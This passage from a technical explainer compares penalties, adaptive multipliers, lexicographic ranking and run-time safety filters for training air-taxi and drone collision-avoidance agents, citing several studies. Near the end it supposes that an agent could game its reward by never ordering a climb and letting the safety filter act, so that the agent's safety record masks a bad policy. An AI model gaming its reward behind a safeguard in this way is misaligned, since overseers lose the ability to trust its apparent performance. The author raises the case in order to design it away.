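where ε measures how closely the network can match any policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that multiplies the error by 100. They also concede that many networks in use output only an average action, sometimes with a variance, and so aren't flexible enough for the result to apply. The Austin agent outputs a separate probability for each of its three actions, which helps. But the proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state, while each Austin aircraft observes only its neighbours, without their directions of flight, and shares the airspace with others that are still learning. I would expect the theorem to be a useful guide there, though not a guarantee.

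The gap can also return when designers don't fully trust their simulator and require the limit to hold across a range of possible environments. The multiplier method may then fall short of the true optimum. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* gives an example where this happens, and the gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment.

Air traffic designers face this problem because no simulator is exact. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents a training method that doesn't assume a zero duality gap.

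### Penalties or limits

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are "often the wrong default" for non-negotiable requirements. One of their reasons is that a weighted sum can miss the best solution. This reason is weaker in reinforcement learning, where an agent can mix policies, than for a model that has to settle on a single answer, but it still applies. In the invented example, the two extreme policies tie at a weight of 1.25, and the formula doesn't determine how often to use each.

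The argument Ramirez and colleagues make about tuning carries over better. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to the 70% target. The 14 smallest gave at most 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes hit the target, and accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came nearest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues admit that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, but each attempt takes a full training run. The multiplier made a run only about 5% longer.

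They also argue that limits make designers more accountable. Cutting the weight on separation from 0.9 to 0.8 can pass for routine tuning, but raising the permitted losses of separation from one per episode to two is a visible change that somebody has to defend.

In their view, penalties remain reasonable for preferences. An air-taxi designer could therefore set a limit on losses of separation and keep the penalties for energy and noise. The climb penalty would remain, but the designer would not have to guess its weight against safety.

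The designer would still have to choose a limit on losses of separation. Murthy and colleagues' separation-only agent averaged 0.68 losses in familiar traffic and 0.94 in unfamiliar traffic. Such an agent might be unable to meet a limit of 0.5, and the multiplier would then keep rising, shrinking the relative weight of energy. Ramirez and colleagues treat endless growth in the multiplier as a useful warning that the agent can't meet the constraint. If the limit were 0.8, an agent could meet it in training but exceed it in unfamiliar traffic.

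A limit on an average can also allow rare disasters. An average limit of one loss of separation per episode permits 99 episodes with none and one with 100, and it counts a pass at 149 metres the same as a collision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes an exercise comparing a limit on expected cost with a rule for every state, for both collision avoidance and average delay. A limit on expected cost makes sense for delays, but collision avoidance needs a rule for every state because passengers need protection in every encounter.

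Multipliers can also be difficult to train, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes finding the right ones as relatively simple. On one of Ramirez and colleagues' test problems, the plain update never converges, so they had to damp it, which adds another setting to tune.

### What happened with drones

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, compared fixed and adaptive multipliers on a drone flying between cylindrical obstacles. Their method improves the policy by differentiating the simulator's equations rather than by the usual trial and error, but the multiplier works the same way. They tested each policy on 10,240 flights. Task cost measures how smoothly the drone flew and how closely it kept to its intended speed; lower is better.

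| Training method | Flights with a collision | Flights reaching the goal | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 4 | 99.23% | 100% | 0.34 |
| Multiplier fixed at 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% | 6.76 |
| Multiplier fixed at 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% | 12.05 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 0.44% | 100% | 1.17 |
| Earlier penalty-based method | 0% | 100% | 1.70 |

The adaptive multiplier settled at 2.29, lower than the fixed value that produced a collision on almost every flight, so its final size can't explain the result. Its changes during training must have mattered, and a designer who used 2.29 as a fixed penalty might get a terrible policy.

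The table's last row is less favorable to constraints. A penalty-based method from earlier work avoided every collision, although its task cost was 45% higher. In unfamiliar conditions, with eight obstacles instead of four, it reached the goal on 58.3% of flights, compared with 99.0% for the adaptive multiplier. Both methods still hit obstacles on some of these flights.

The constrained policy also exceeded its danger limit on the test flights. Tan and colleagues set the limit at 0.35 during training, but their measure of danger averaged 0.571 in testing. The test flights all had obstacles in the way, so they were probably harder than the typical training flight.

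The results depended heavily on what the constraint measured. Tan and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the maximum danger during a flight. A competing method limited the total danger over the whole flight, and its results varied widely with the limit. At a limit of 5, it reached the goal on only 10.3% of flights, and at 40 it collided on 92.75%. When the researchers ranked flights by each measure, the approximate maximum placed a colliding flight above a collision-free one 99.8% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the sum.

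The Austin separation term is also a sum, so prolonged but harmless crowding outweighs brief danger. A limit on that sum would have the same fault. Designers would do better to limit losses of separation or how close aircraft come to each other.

Their multiplier also failed to settle until they capped the measure of danger. Without a cap, deep collisions raised the multiplier sharply while safe flights barely lowered it, so it climbed throughout training.

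Constraints don't remove every hand-chosen weight. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) adapts a multiplier for a drone, but the quantity it limits is a collision signal plus a weighted term for flying too close to obstacles. A designer still has to choose that weight, which sets how much a near miss counts relative to a collision.

### Raising the penalty during training

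*Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient UAV-ISAC* (Guo and Lai, 2026) keeps weighted penalties but changes them on a schedule. A simulated drone locates three survivors and sends data to three rescue teams. Over the first 3,000 of 5,000 training episodes, the weight on poor communication and sensing rises from 0.5 to 5.0, and the requirements get stricter. This way, the drone can learn to navigate before it has to meet the full requirements.

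The energy model adds 12 joules for each metre climbed and nothing for descending. Climbing the full permitted height range of 100 metres uses as much energy as 15 seconds of hovering. The agent's reward includes data delivered per unit of energy, so a climb can increase the reward if it improves the radio link enough to outweigh the extra energy.

In 2,000 test scenarios, the drone delivered 0.72 megabits per joule, compared with 0.21 for the best competing method. In a separate test of 100 scenarios, it completed 91% of missions, and removing the sensing penalty cut this to 14%. Guo and Lai didn't test a version that differed only in having a fixed penalty weight, so the rising weight may explain only part of these results. There was also only one drone, so the penalties didn't address separation. A 9% failure rate might be tolerable for a radio survey, but not for keeping passenger aircraft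 apart.

The schedule raises the weight whether or not the agent is violating the requirements, whereas a multiplier responds to violations. A schedule is simpler and can't oscillate. It might also have helped Badea and colleagues' agent, which never learned to use its second altitude level under a heavy penalty. A small initial penalty would have given the agent time to learn when that level was useful.

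### Letting energy break ties

A designer may not know what level of safety is achievable, and so have no sensible limit to set. Lexicographic reinforcement learning ranks the goals instead. The agent maximises the first goal and uses the second only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that applies this to each action. The agent keeps every action whose expected score on the first goal is within a small tolerance of the best, then chooses among those using the second goal.

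Suppose an air taxi's expected separation score is −0.20 if it climbs, −0.21 if it descends and −0.40 if it holds altitude. With a tolerance of 0.02, climbing and descending are both allowed, and the agent descends because that carries no energy penalty. With no tolerance, it must climb. With a tolerance of 0.25, holding is also allowed, so the agent can again hold altitude to avoid the energy penalty for climbing.

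The tolerance is hard to avoid because learned scores almost never tie exactly, so without it energy would have no influence. But the sacrifices it allows on the first goal add up over a flight, and Skalse and colleagues prove that their total is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.02 and γ of 0.99, that limit is 2, which is as much as the Austin separation term subtracts, before weighting, over 20 steps beside a close neighbour.

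A ranking and a limit lead to different behavior once the aircraft are reasonably safe. An agent limited to an average of one loss of separation per episode can turn to saving energy when it averages 0.9, whereas under a strict ranking it should accept any number of extra climbs to get from 0.9 to 0.89. The top goal therefore has to measure danger, because if it were the Austin crowding measure, aircraft would keep changing levels to thin out harmless traffic.

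Ranking safety first helps only if the agent can learn how to be safe, and results in simple test environments were mixed. In a grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic agent was the safest but never earned any reward for reaching the goal. At a busy road junction, every method tested had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random.

One compromise is to give safety priority only until it reaches a threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) warn in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods of this type lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They propose fixes that work in many cases.

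### Overriding a refusal to climb

Limits and rankings shape what the agent learns. A run-time safety filter works during the flight, checking each action and replacing it if it is too dangerous. The filter needs a safety margin, such as the amount by which two aircraft could still exceed their minimum distance if both did their best to avoid each other. One common rule, which appears in the exercises of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is

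h(next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now)

where h is the margin and η is a fraction between 0 and 1. With η at 0.2, a margin of 500 metres can shrink to 400 in one step and to 320 in the next, but it can never reach zero.

If holding level would break the rule and climbing wouldn't, the filter commands a climb, regardless of what the agent has learned from the climb penalty. It has to do so early. In the Austin head-on encounter, it would have roughly 30 seconds to act, and it would need the neighbour's direction of flight, which the Austin policy doesn't have.

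In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) built a filter for small drones and simulated air taxis that changes the agent's chosen turn or acceleration as little as possible. It works well for two aircraft. With three, avoiding one neighbour can mean flying towards another. In one example, the aircraft come too close even though every pair started from a safe position.

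Choi and colleagues train the agent to avoid such situations by penalising it when more than one other aircraft is close by and approaching. The filter deals with the most urgent neighbour. They leave the filter off for the first half of training, because an agent that the filter keeps correcting explores too little. They prefer this design partly because, they say, training with multipliers is often unstable.

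A safety filter can prevent separation violations entirely, which a limit on averages can't do. In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones with a safety filter never came too close to each other, while the two comparison methods ended training with violation rates of 3% and 4.7%.

But a filter can also hide a bad policy. If the reward penalises only the climbs that the agent orders, the agent can avoid the penalty by holding its level in every conflict until the filter orders the climb. The aircraft stay apart, so the safety record looks excellent, but the policy has learned never to order a climb. To prevent this, designers should train the agent on the action the aircraft actually flew and apply the penalty whether the agent or the filter ordered the climb.

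An agent that relies on its filter also weakens protection meant for other failures. Katz and colleagues describe collision avoidance as the last of several independent layers of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control. They cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it. A policy that let eight times as many conflicts reach that last layer would cancel the benefit. Designers can check for this reliance by counting how often the filter intervenes and running the same simulated traffic with it switched off.
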